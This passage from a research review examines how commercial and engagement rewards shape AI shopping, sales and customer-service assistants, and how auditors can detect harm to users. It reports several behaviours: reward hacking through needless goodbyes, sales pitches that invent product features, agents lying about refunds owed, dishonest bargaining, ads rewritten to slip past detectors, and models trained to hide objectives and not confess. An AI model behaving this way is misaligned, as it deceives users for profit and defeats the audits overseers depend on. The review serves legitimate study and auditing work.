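A company could reverse this incentive by having the app add the label, so that the assistant can't remove it. Replies that promoted a sponsored item would then always carry the label and lose points for it, while other replies would not. This approach is harder to apply to margins, because almost every product earns the shop something. Ratings would probably reflect steering toward high-margin products only if people gave them after finding out how good the products were.

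## Training experiments with commercial or engagement rewards

Some researchers have put a commercial signal, or something close to one, into the reward. Meta did this with its deployed chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to earn more "love" reactions, which are hearts that users can add by pressing and holding a reply.

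### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. Hearts are therefore a proxy for retention, which is an indirect revenue term. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, so training a model to collect hearts wouldn't necessarily increase retention.

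The training combined three reward models. One scored helpfulness and another scored safety, both trained on expert annotators' judgements. The third predicted how likely a user was to give the reply a heart. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three resulting versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

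| Weight on hearts | Replies that got a heart | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.110% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.128% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest weight produced about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The gain at the smaller weight could be anywhere from 1% to 19%, and the true range is probably wider, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person may send many.

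The effect on retention would be tiny even if hearts made people come back. If the retention analysis counted hearts as a share of all replies, an increase of 0.028 percentage points would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues report the A/B test's effect on hearts, but not on retention.

The helpfulness scores come from the reward model, not from users. Their zero point is arbitrary, so a 16% drop doesn't mean that the assistant was 16% less helpful. The ratio between the two drops is more informative because it doesn't depend on the zero point. Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in hearts and quadrupled the loss of helpfulness. For small weights, theory predicts that the loss would grow ninefold if the assistant started at the true optimum for users, and threefold if it started from a flawed proxy. The result is closer to the prediction for a flawed proxy,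 but two trained versions are too few to establish a pattern.

Han and colleagues' scores for helpfulness and safety both fell, although they describe the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". People rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, which explains the fall in safety.

Most of the visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

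### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Users were presumably rewarding the conversation, but the reward model learned to associate hearts with the goodbye. A goodbye could then raise the score of any reply, even if the user had just said hello. In one example, the version trained with the largest weight on this reward repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

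The training method made this shortcut easy to find. The assistant wrote four replies to each prompt, and training reinforced the highest-scoring one. An uncommon habit is nearly four times as likely to appear in a set of four replies as in a single reply, and each time a reply with a goodbye scored highest, training made goodbyes more common.

The KL penalty and the helpfulness training both discouraged needless goodbyes, but neither became stronger when the weight on hearts tripled, so the incentive to say goodbye outgrew them. The log-odds formula predicts this for any habit that earns extra reward. The helpfulness training also worked only indirectly, because each reward model had its own set of prompts. When the assistant was trained on the hearts prompts, no helpfulness score counted against a needless goodbye.

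A weight of 0.1 produced a milder version of the same behaviour. Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes and recorded no visible reward hacking, but the share of replies containing "bye" almost tripled. At both 0.1 and 0.3, the assistant asked roughly half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?" A team that looked only for absurd conversations would have noticed the problem at 0.3 but not at 0.1.

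The goodbyes probably didn't help Meta either. A company that earns money from each message would lose income if its assistant kept ending conversations. Rewards for hearts, messages and return visits can therefore teach an assistant conflicting behaviors, even though a company might adopt any of them for commercial reasons.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. This would replace the weighted sum with a minimum helpfulness score, and would probably stop the pointless goodbyes. But it would protect users only as far as the helpfulness score reflects what is good for them.

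The predicted number of hearts can also influence an assistant without being used in its training. Han and colleagues scored ten earlier models, none of which Meta had trained to earn hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts those models produced in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the score, together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide which models to release. A company that did so would gradually select for whatever earns hearts, including a cheerful tone.

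### Training advertisements on clicks

Another Meta experiment used a reward much closer to revenue. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to reword ads. An advertiser writes an ad, gets several variations from the model and chooses which ones to run.

The reward model was trained on old Facebook ads that had the same picture and audience but different text. The text with the higher click rate counted as the preferred one. The rest of the training was much like ordinary RLHF, with a KL penalty. It also included a length penalty, because the language model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

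A ten-week test in early 2024, with almost 35,000 advertisers in the United States, compared the model with one that had only learned to imitate good ads. The click rate was about 3.3%, up from 3.1% with the imitation model, a relative gain of 6.7% with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 13%. Advertisers using the new model also created 18.5% more ad variations.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers ultimately want purchases and that clicks are a proxy. They trained on clicks because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is a much noisier signal. If Facebook has this problem, a headphone shop probably would too. A company that wanted to train its assistant on sales might end up training it on clicks or engagement, which are even less closely tied than sales to whether the customer bought something good.

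The experiment didn't measure what happened to people after they clicked, so it's unclear whether the new text helped more of them find something they wanted or made more of them curious about something they didn't need. Advertisers also had to approve each text before it ran. A conversational recommender writes its descriptions during the conversation, so nobody can check them before the user sees them.

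### Sales pitches for simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether commercial training makes a model less honest. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions. In separate experiments, the models wrote election statements and social media posts.

For each product, the model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini with different life stories, commented on both and picked one. In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred, while the other method also trained it to predict their comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful. Afterwards, GPT-4o compared new pitches with the product descriptions and flagged any that misrepresented the product.

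In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention what it was made of. After training with comments, the model's pitch promoted the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers couldn't check such details, so the model could win them over with an invented one without being penalized.

The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure means the trained Llama model won 56.3% of its contests with the original model, 6.3 points above an even split. The second means the share of Llama's pitches with a misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The two figures come from different training methods. The simpler method produced the 6.3% gain but raised misrepresentation only to 2.41%.

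The rise from 2.28% to 2.60% amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of the checks it flagged 26 from each model. The whole difference comes from the other check, in which it flagged 18 pitches from the original model and 28 from the trained one. This result alone is too weak to show that training made the model less honest.

The table shows the main results for false or unsupported claims.

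| Task | Model | Before training | Simpler method | With comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Election statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Election statements | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

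Qwen's social media posts changed the most, with the number containing false information rising from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, which is very unlikely to be chance. For Llama's posts, the number fell from about 80 to 57, even though they also won more contests after training. The two models ended up with similar rates, so training may have moved both towards a style that this audience liked.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with customers described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. On average, false information in election statements didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose again, and it rose in all eight comparisons across the two audiences, two models and two training methods. These comparisons aren't independent, because they share test products and starting models, but their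 agreement is better evidence than the 14% figure. The largest increase in percentage points was from 2.44% to 3.58%, or about 12 more pitches.

Most of the commercial gain must have come from something other than false claims. Fewer than 3% of Llama's pitches contained a false claim after training with comments, but real people preferred those pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This fits the theory that common habits, such as emphasis and choice of adjectives, change before rare ones. Qwen's pitches for the first audience are harder to reconcile with the idea that models gain sales by becoming less honest, because they contained more misrepresentation after training but won hardly any more contests.

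El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI blocked the training on election content, but El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training a model to make sales.

### Training a refund agent to favour the company

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports a more direct test. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own practice dialogues from KnownLieBench, their benchmark for whether customer service agents lie about what the company owes.

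One reward favoured dialogues that ended as the company wanted, for example with store credit instead of a refund to the customer's card. Another favoured dialogues in which a judge model found a lie. The researchers also reversed each reward, favouring the outcome the customer was owed or the absence of a lie. They used up to three training methods: imitating the best dialogues, direct preference optimisation, and online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new dialogues as it learns.

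They then gave each model new cases and private instructions that included a business reason to deny the customer's request. The last column shows the 95% margin of error for the change, in percentage points.

| What training rewarded | Method | Lied before | Lied after | Range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's preferred outcome | Imitation | 51% | 52% | −8 to +9 |
| Company's preferred outcome | Preference optimisation | 51% | 50% | −8 to +8 |
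| Company's preferred outcome | Online learning | 51% | 53% | −6 to +10 |
| Lies | Imitation | 47% | 52% | −4 to +13 |
| Lies | Preference optimisation | 47% | 55% | −1 to +15 |
| Outcome the customer was owed | Imitation | 51% | 40% | −18 to −3 |
| Outcome the customer was owed | Preference optimisation | 51% | 45% | −14 to +2 |
| Outcome the customer was owed | Online learning | 51% | 49% | −10 to +6 |
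| No lies | Imitation | 47% | 45% | −11 to +6 |
| No lies | Preference optimisation | 47% | 46% | −10 to +7 |

No reward that favoured the company raised lying by more than chance could explain. Training the model to imitate dialogues in which customers got what they were owed lowered lying by 11 points. By a rough calculation, that drop is still statistically significant, though barely, after correcting for ten comparisons. In a matched example, the original model invented a rule that customers who close their account can only get store credit. After this training, the model refunded the customer's card.

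These results don't show that commercial rewards are harmless, because the ranges still allow increases of 8 to 15 points. The model also had fewer examples of commercial success to learn from, since only 10% of its practice dialogues ended as the company wanted, while 49% ended with the customer getting what they were owed. The online training lasted just 50 steps, and the researchers didn't adjust the training settings to make any of the rewards more effective.

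A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, lied 21% of the time before training, 23–25% after training for the company and 17–18% after training for the customer. The differences are in the expected direction, but this test was much too small to confirm them.

Training on dialogues that the judge had graded for lies also raised the success rate of lies the model told without a business reason, from 41% to about 77%. The rate rose whether the reward favoured lying or not lying, so practice with these dialogues probably caused the increase. An audit that only counted lies would not have detected it.

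### Bargaining for its own gain

Rewards for making money had a much clearer effect when models haggled over prices. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) gave two models the roles of buyer and seller. Suppose they negotiate over a kilogram of rice. The buyer could get it elsewhere for $2 and the seller could sell it elsewhere for $1, so any price in between benefits both. In each round, both send a message and a price. If the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

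They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to capture as much of that $1 as possible, with no reward if the negotiation failed. In the main tests, the trained model had access to the other side's limit, but not vice versa.

A trained buyer lowered the average price by about 45 cents in this example. A trained seller raised it by 35 or 47 cents, depending on the training algorithm. The 47-cent increase put the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better not to buy. The buyer was a small model with its reasoning switched off, and a person who knew the price elsewhere might well have refused. Still, the experiment measured a loss to the other party, which neither of Meta's experiments did.

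Honesty also fell, by 0.35 points for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for the trained seller, although honesty was not part of the reward. GPT-5.2, which could see both limits, rated honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against one's own interest), where 2 meant withholding information without lying.

The wording of the messages may have changed less than these ratings suggest. In one example from a model trained in both roles, the messages before and after training were almost equally bland, but the trained model's offers went beyond what the other side could accept. Some of the fall in honesty could therefore reflect tougher offers. Software that checked only an agent's statements might miss such a change.

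When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself, it reached fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14% of what was available. Training made the model better at taking a larger share but worse at reaching deals that benefited both sides.

The reward for these negotiating agents contained no user term, so the result is closer to what a shopping assistant might do with a very large revenue weight than with a small one. But people in a negotiation know that the other side is looking after itself, while someone who asks an assistant for advice expects it to be on their side and may be less guarded.

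### Why the three experiments disagree

The three experiments on dishonesty differ in how often the model got useful feedback, how it learned and what counted as dishonest.

| | El and Zou | KnownLieBench | Miceli-Barone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial feedback | A winner for every pair of pitches | 10% of dialogues ended in the company's favour | A score for every negotiation |
| Training | One round of imitating winners | Imitation, preference optimisation or 50 online steps | Online learning, 1,024 negotiations per step |
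| What counted as dishonest | A claim the product description doesn't support | A false claim the judge could quote | A rating that also covers misleading and withholding |
| Result | Small rise in sales pitches | No clear rise | Clear fall in honesty |

The first two results are compatible. In El and Zou's sales experiment, misrepresentation rose by about one percentage point at most. KnownLieBench can't detect a change that small, because its margin of error is about 8 points in each direction. The results are also compatible in relative terms, since a 14% increase on a base rate of 51% would be about 7 points, which is still within the margin for every reward that favoured the company.

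The bargaining agents got the most informative feedback. A slightly better price earned a slightly better score, so the model could improve in small steps. The honesty rating could also capture a shift from withholding information to misleading, which a count of lies would miss. Either difference might explain the clearer result, and so might the task itself. Rerunning KnownLieBench with a reward that gives partial credit, such as the amount of money the company keeps, could show whether the reward made the difference.

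Companies would have an advantage over the KnownLieBench researchers because a busy shop could collect thousands of profitable conversations even if only one in a hundred ended in the sale it wanted. More data wouldn't entirely solve the problem, since Meta found purchases too noisy to train on even with Facebook's data. But the lack of a clear effect in a small experiment is weak evidence that a large company would see none.

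### Judging advice after the outcome

A model can also learn to serve users worse when its reward contains no revenue. One example is the first chatbot in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, which learned from judgements made at the end of each conversation. In related simulations, satisfaction kept rising during training while true utility fell below zero. Liang and colleagues found a similar gap between satisfaction and utility when chatbots recommended restaurants or advised on courses.

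The proposed explanation is that customers rate the chatbot at the end of the conversation, when they have to guess how good the product will be. The chatbot's own words influence that guess, so it can earn a better rating by raising expectations instead of giving better advice. Typically, it exaggerated or invented a product's good points and played down the bad ones.

Showing the judge a simulated outcome removes this incentive. The simulation uses the product's actual features, so the chatbot can't change the outcome with flattering words. Even if the simulation contains mistakes, they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer.

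Training a shopping assistant on customers' first impressions may also harm its behaviour outside shopping. Liang and colleagues trained models only on shopping, then gave them general tests. A Llama model trained on immediate judgements refused 58% of requests in a privacy test, down from 62% before training. When trained with simulated outcomes instead, it refused 71%, and it made fewer factual errors than before training in most of the tests. The models were small and the differences modest.

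Simulated outcomes improve the user term but don't change the weight on revenue. If the headphone shop judged its assistant this way and then added a commission to the reward, recommending the more expensive pair would still earn the higher reward once λ was large enough. But the commuter's loss would be limited to λ times the extra margin, and that limit would be more reliable than with judgements made at the end of the chat.

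The simulation also has to include whatever matters to the customer. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, it included each customer's requirement and every product's features. A simulation that covered noise cancelling but not weight would give the heavy headphones a good rating.

### The missing experiment

We found no public study that trains an assistant on actual revenue and also measures whether its users end up better off. A company may well have run one privately.

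*Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2025) proposes training a conversational recommender on signals such as sales, engagement and survey scores. A compliance check would block replies that break the law or company rules. The paper describes the design and algorithms but reports no experiment.

*E-GenRM* (2026) describes a shopping assistant on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, that was trained with a reward model for the quality of its help. The paper reports higher user satisfaction in a 14-day live test. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes an assistant on RedNote, a Chinese social media app, that was trained with several rewards at once. It reports that engagement rose.

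*PageLLM* (2025) reports on a model that arranges search results in an online shop. In a test with over 10 million users, the total value of sales rose by 0.44% and purchases per user by 1.01%. If both figures cover the same users, the average value of a purchase fell by about 0.6%. People may have found better-value products or made more small purchases.

| Study | What the reward measured | What the researchers measured in people |
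|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety | Hearts |
| Jiang and colleagues | Predicted clicks | Clicks |
| *E-GenRM* | Quality of shopping help | Satisfaction |
| *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* | Several qualities of an answer | Engagement |
| *PageLLM* | Quality of the page and its items | Clicks, purchases and sales |
| Liang and colleagues | A simulated customer's judgement | Ratings, regret and whether the product met the need |

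Only Liang and colleagues measured something close to welfare, and their reward contained no revenue. It is understandable that no experiment combined the two. Companies know what each conversation earns but have little reason to publish evidence that earning more hurts their customers. Academics can assign needs to participants and check whether a product meets them, but they rarely see sales data or margins.

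An academic team could fill part of the gap without a company's help. Liang and colleagues' simulated shop already has prices, product features and a measure of true utility. The team could give each product a margin, add λ times the margin of whatever the customer buys to the reward, and train the same model at several values of λ. Testing those models on people would show how much utility people lose for each extra dollar of margin, and whether their ratings fall too. The margins would be invented, as they were in the film simulations, so the team would need to vary whether the most profitable products suit customers well or badly.

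## Methods for detecting harm to users

Reviewers can catch a shopping assistant misstating a fact or ignoring a request by reading its conversations and checking whether each recommendation fits what the user said. But this check can miss other harms. In Li's synthetic test, a sponsor can influence only the question the assistant asks, and Li gives an example in which the recommendation fits the conversation and still harms the user.

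### The same conversation with two different users

Li compares two pairs of headphones, each scored from 0 to 10 on sound (our label, since Li leaves this quality unnamed), wearing comfort and battery life. Pair A costs 103 and scores 9, 4 and 6. Pair B costs 114 and scores 4, 10 and 6. To value a pair, Li divides its scores by ten, weights them by how much the user cares about each quality, and subtracts a small penalty for the higher price. The two users have opposite priorities.

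| | Weight on sound | Weight on comfort | Weight on battery life | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| Second user | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.530 | 0.801 |

The assistant asks which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life. Both users truthfully answer comfort, and the recommender picks B for both. B is right for the second user but leaves the first user 0.235 worse off. The two conversations are identical, so a reader can't tell which user got the wrong headphones.

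The recommender chose well given the answer it had, since B is worth 0.663 on average and A only 0.645 if the two kinds of user are equally common. The harm came from the question, which compared B's strength with a quality on which the pairs are equal. A question about sound and comfort would have distinguished the two kinds of user, and the recommender could then have given each the better pair for them, worth 0.781 on average.

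Li could calculate these losses only because the test fixed each user's preferences in advance. An auditor of a real shop wouldn't know them.

### An experiment with slanted questions

Li then had a language model write the questions in 40 cases. Each case had two products, one of them sponsored, and a simulated user with fixed preferences. The model got one of three instructions. The neutral instruction was to ask about a useful trade-off. The mild one added that the platform benefits from the sponsored product, but that the model should stay helpful. The targeted one was to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the other product's. A separate recommender then chose between the two products.

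The recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after targeted ones. The targeted questions left 12 users worse off and none better off. They did no harm in the 16 cases where the sponsored product was already the best choice.

The mild instruction changed no recommendations, and the model still asked about both important qualities in 39 of the 40 cases. This is some evidence that a model doesn't slant its questions as soon as it learns of a commercial interest. But seeing no changes in 40 cases is compatible with a true rate of changed recommendations of up to about 7%, and all the cases reuse the same basic trade-off.

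Li gave a judge model 20 of the targeted conversations. The judge rated all 20 recommendations consistent with the visible evidence, including five that left the user more than 0.05 worse off. It also checked separately whether the question had covered the important trade-off, and failed all 20 conversations. An audit that includes this check can therefore detect one-sided questions. It still can't identify the users who lost out, because the judge failed the 15 conversations with little or no loss as well as the five with a larger one.

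Li also tried to guarantee a good outcome by calculating the most a user could lose, given their answer. The system accepted a recommendation only if this worst case was at most 0.05, and otherwise asked a neutral question. It accepted only 16 of the 40 recommendations that followed targeted questions. The sponsored product was in fact best in 16 of the 40, but the system rejected 12 of those. After the extra questions, users did only as well as if the assistant had asked a neutral question at the start.

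### Randomising which items earn money

An auditor who can't observe users' preferences can still measure steering by controlling which items earn money. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Because sponsorship was unrelated to quality, readers unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and anything above that is steering. Random assignment avoids the problem with auditing Amazon's own brands, which might have ranked highly because of qualities the auditors couldn't see.

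A known baseline also reduces the number of people a test needs. About 3,200 shoppers give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22%. An audit comparing accounts with and without ads would need about 13,000 conversations to detect the same change. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, 22.4% of people using the search page chose sponsored books, but with only about 400 people per version, the researchers couldn't distinguish that rate from chance.

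The headphone shop could flip a coin before each conversation to decide which of two pairs earns a bonus, then tell the assistant the result. If the plain pair sells in 40% of conversations when it earns the bonus and in 25% when it doesn't, the bonus accounts for the 15-point difference.

This won't work if the revenue term was in the training reward, because the model has already learned which products to favour. The developer would have to randomise before training. It could take 1,000 products, include the margins of a random 500 in the reward, and later compare how often the assistant recommends each half. Even then, the test would miss habits that increase sales of every product equally, such as urging people to buy today.

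Choosing sponsored items at random also measures influence rather than harm, because those items are on average no worse than the others. Measuring harm requires a comparison group and a record of what happened to its members.

### Keeping some users on a version without the revenue term

With a ranking score, a company can create a comparison group by setting λ to zero for a random sample of users. Meta did something similar when it tested different weights on hearts, including zero. With a trained assistant, the company has to train a second version in the same way but without the revenue term. Ideally it would train several copies of each version, because two training runs with the same reward can produce different assistants.

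The comparison group is useful only if revenue hasn't affected its version of the assistant in some other way. If the company picked the starting model because it earned more, or trained both versions on conversations from an assistant that steers users toward profitable choices, both groups share a bias that comparing them can't reveal.

Some advertising designs would produce an ad-free answer to every question, which could be compared with the sponsored one. *Sponsored Question Answering* (Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) proposes that a platform first write an answer without considering money, then blend each advertiser's ad into a separate copy. An auction then picks the copy with the highest sum of user utility and bid.

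Suppose the original answer is worth 90 cents to the user. One sponsored copy is worth 60 cents to the user and has a bid of 50 cents, while another is worth 80 cents and has a bid of 20 cents. The first wins by $1.10 to $1.00, and its advertiser pays 40 cents. The user gets an answer worth 30 cents less than the original. The auction ranks the sponsored copies only against each other, so it doesn't detect this loss. But the platform would have both the original and the winning copy, so an auditor could ask people to compare them. As with any comparison group, this works only if revenue didn't influence the original answer.

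### Measuring what happens after the purchase

The comparison also needs an outcome that the assistant can't improve just by sounding convincing. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues showed that ratings at the end of the chat aren't enough. Returns, later regret and repeat purchases are better measures, although each is incomplete.

A return shows that somebody disliked a product enough to send it back. But many people keep headphones that hurt because returning them is a nuisance, and nobody can return a meal they have eaten or a flight they have taken. People may also take more trouble to return a $300 pair than a $50 pair that suits them equally badly, so a revenue term that favors expensive products could raise returns without making the matches any worse.

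A survey a month after a purchase can detect regret among people who kept the product, although those who reply may differ from those who don't. Repeat purchases are a useful measure only for things people buy often. Neither measure captures the loss to a user who never heard about a better product.

The shop could measure that loss directly by finding buyers who would get different headphone recommendations from the versions with and without the revenue term. It could send them both pairs and let them keep one at its normal price after a month. If the versions were equally good for users, buyers would keep each version's recommendation about half the time. Around 200 buyers would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference. The test would be expensive per person, and it couldn't show whether buyers would prefer a product that neither version recommends.

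### How many users a test needs

Most companies would rely on returns, because they already record them. For a rate such as returns, a common rule of thumb gives the number of buyers needed in each group as

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual rate and d is the change to be detected. With this many buyers, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If returns are normally 5.0%, the rule gives the following numbers.

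| Returns rise to | Buyers in each group |
|---|---|
| 6.0% | about 8,000 |
| 5.5% | about 30,000 |
| 5.1% | about 760,000 |

Detecting a change one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many buyers. If one conversation in twenty ends in a purchase, getting 760,000 buyers in each group takes about 15 million conversations per group. Few shops could run that test, yet a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the return rate would mean 50,000 extra returns a year at a company with 50 million annual sales. A test with 30,000 buyers per group would miss a rise that small more than nine times in ten, so finding "no significant increase" would be very weak evidence of safety.

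Better outcome measures can make harm much easier to detect. A study would need about 22 people in each group to detect the gap in regret rates between Liang and colleagues' two chatbots, 64% and 23%.

A small average change can also hide a large loss for a few people. Suppose the revenue term changes the recommendation for one buyer in fifty and doubles those buyers' return rate from 5% to 10%. The overall return rate rises only to 5.1%. If the company records what both versions would have recommended to each buyer, it can exclude buyers who would have received the same recommendation from both. It then needs about 430 affected buyers per group to detect the increase, or around 22,000 buyers per group in total instead of 760,000. Recording both recommendations is easier for a ranked list than for a conversation, because two assistants may ask different questions from the start and get different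 information.

Another way to detect small harms is to withhold all revenue-driven changes from one group of users and measure the changes' combined effect. If ten changes each raise the return rate by 0.1 percentage points, that group's rate stays at 5.0% while everyone else's reaches 6.0%, and about 8,000 buyers per group are enough to detect the difference. The group should still get improvements unrelated to revenue, since a better search function that only other users get could hide the harm. The group should also stay in place for a long time, because Pandora's listeners took over a year to react fully to extra ads.

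### Finding ads woven into replies

People outside the company can't create these groups, but they can collect an assistant's replies and check them for hidden advertising. Most readers of the persuasive book descriptions noticed no bias, so researchers have tried to train software to do better.

Schmidt, Zelch and Bevendorff (2024), in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, built an early dataset for ad detection by inserting ads into replies from AI search engines. Language models struggled when simply asked to find the ads. Smaller models trained on examples did much better. More than 90% of the replies they flagged contained an ad (precision), and they found more than 90% of the ads (recall).

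Those detectors did worse on new data. In 2025, Touché, an annual set of research competitions, invited teams to detect ads in 6,748 replies, 2,055 of which contained one. Several language models had inserted ads for real products into replies from Brave, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and You.com. According to *Overview of Touché 2025*, by Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, the best of 12 entries had an F1 score of 0.77. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector that flagged every reply would have scored 0.47, and four entries scored lower. One of them, described by Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh (2025) in *Pirate Passau at Touché*, had scored 0.97 in the team's own test but 0.41 in the competition.

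Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, got much better results by training on the newer data. Their best detector labels each word as part of an ad or not. They tested it on ads in different styles, including subtle ones that mention a product as one option among several, and on ads written by newer language models. They also tested a random forest, a simple method that can run on a user's phone.

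| Detector | Ads found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best Touché 2025 entry | 76% | 79% |
| Second-best Touché 2025 entry | 47% | 98% |
| Word-by-word detector, familiar ads | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Word-by-word detector, subtle ads by newer models | 99% | 99.5% |
| Random forest, familiar ads | 91% | 88% |
| Random forest, subtle ads by newer models | 43% | 78% |

The near-perfect results may not hold elsewhere. Heineking and colleagues varied the style of the ads and the model that wrote them, but they kept the same products and used the same 4,316 ad-free replies in every test. Their tests therefore can't show how many false alarms the detector would raise on another assistant's replies.

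False alarms matter because hidden ads may be rarer in practice than in the tests, where almost a third of replies contained one. If an auditor checked 100,000 replies and only 100 contained an ad, the word-by-word detector would find about 99 of them and raise roughly 200 false alarms, which a person could check. The best Touché entry would find 76 and raise about 9,000 false alarms.

A company could also optimise its ads to escape detection. One Touché team repeatedly rewrote its ads and kept the versions that its own detector was least likely to flag. That detector then found only 23% of the team's ads, compared with 66% of other teams'. Similarly, penalising an assistant in training whenever a detector finds an ad could teach it either to advertise less or to advertise in ways the detector misses.

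Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* asks teams to mark the exact words of each ad in a reply and rewrite the reply without them. In its example, a user asks for a cheap cold brew coffee maker. The reply lists three, then adds a passage praising a branded bottle for cold brew tea. A user's own software could cut that passage and leave a useful answer.

None of this would help much against an assistant that had learned to favour high-margin headphones. In these datasets, somebody inserted promotional text into an existing answer. That assistant may list the more expensive pair first and say little about the other one, leaving no extra passage to find or remove. Even when its praise sounds like advertising, the text can't show whether the company earns more from that product.

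### Auditing a model for hidden objectives

Researchers can also look for the preference in the model itself. In an auditing game, they train a model to pursue a hidden objective and ask other people to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Auditing methods include questioning the model, searching its training data, and inspecting its internal activity.

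Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the test many times. They trained 56 models to show one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, promoting themselves or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

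| What the investigator could use | Success rate | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | Messages and the model's instructions |
| Chat and many replies with a forced opening | 51.6% | Control over how a reply begins |
| Chat and many user messages written by the model | 53.2% | Control over the chat format |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% | Control over the chat format |
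| Chat and a version adjusted to be more honest | 22.3% | The model's internal activity |

The three most successful tools make the model produce text outside its usual role. Forcing it to write the user's side of a conversation can reveal what its training conversations were about. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, but when the model wrote user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then checked how the model treated such users and found the bias in at least 14 of 16 runs. A model trained on sales conversations might invent customers who were about to buy. But ordinary users of a chat app can't make the model write user messages, so an outside auditor would need the company's cooperation.

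Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Having the model continue plain text worked for over 80% of the models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. For the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%. Training on profitable conversations is more like learning from example conversations than learning from documents.

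These rates probably overstate how often an investigator would find commercial bias. The investigator knew that every model had something to find, and it faced no penalty for wrong guesses. It reliably found flattery and self-promotion through chat alone because these show up in ordinary replies. It is much harder to notice that an assistant recommends a brand in 26% of conversations instead of 24%. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

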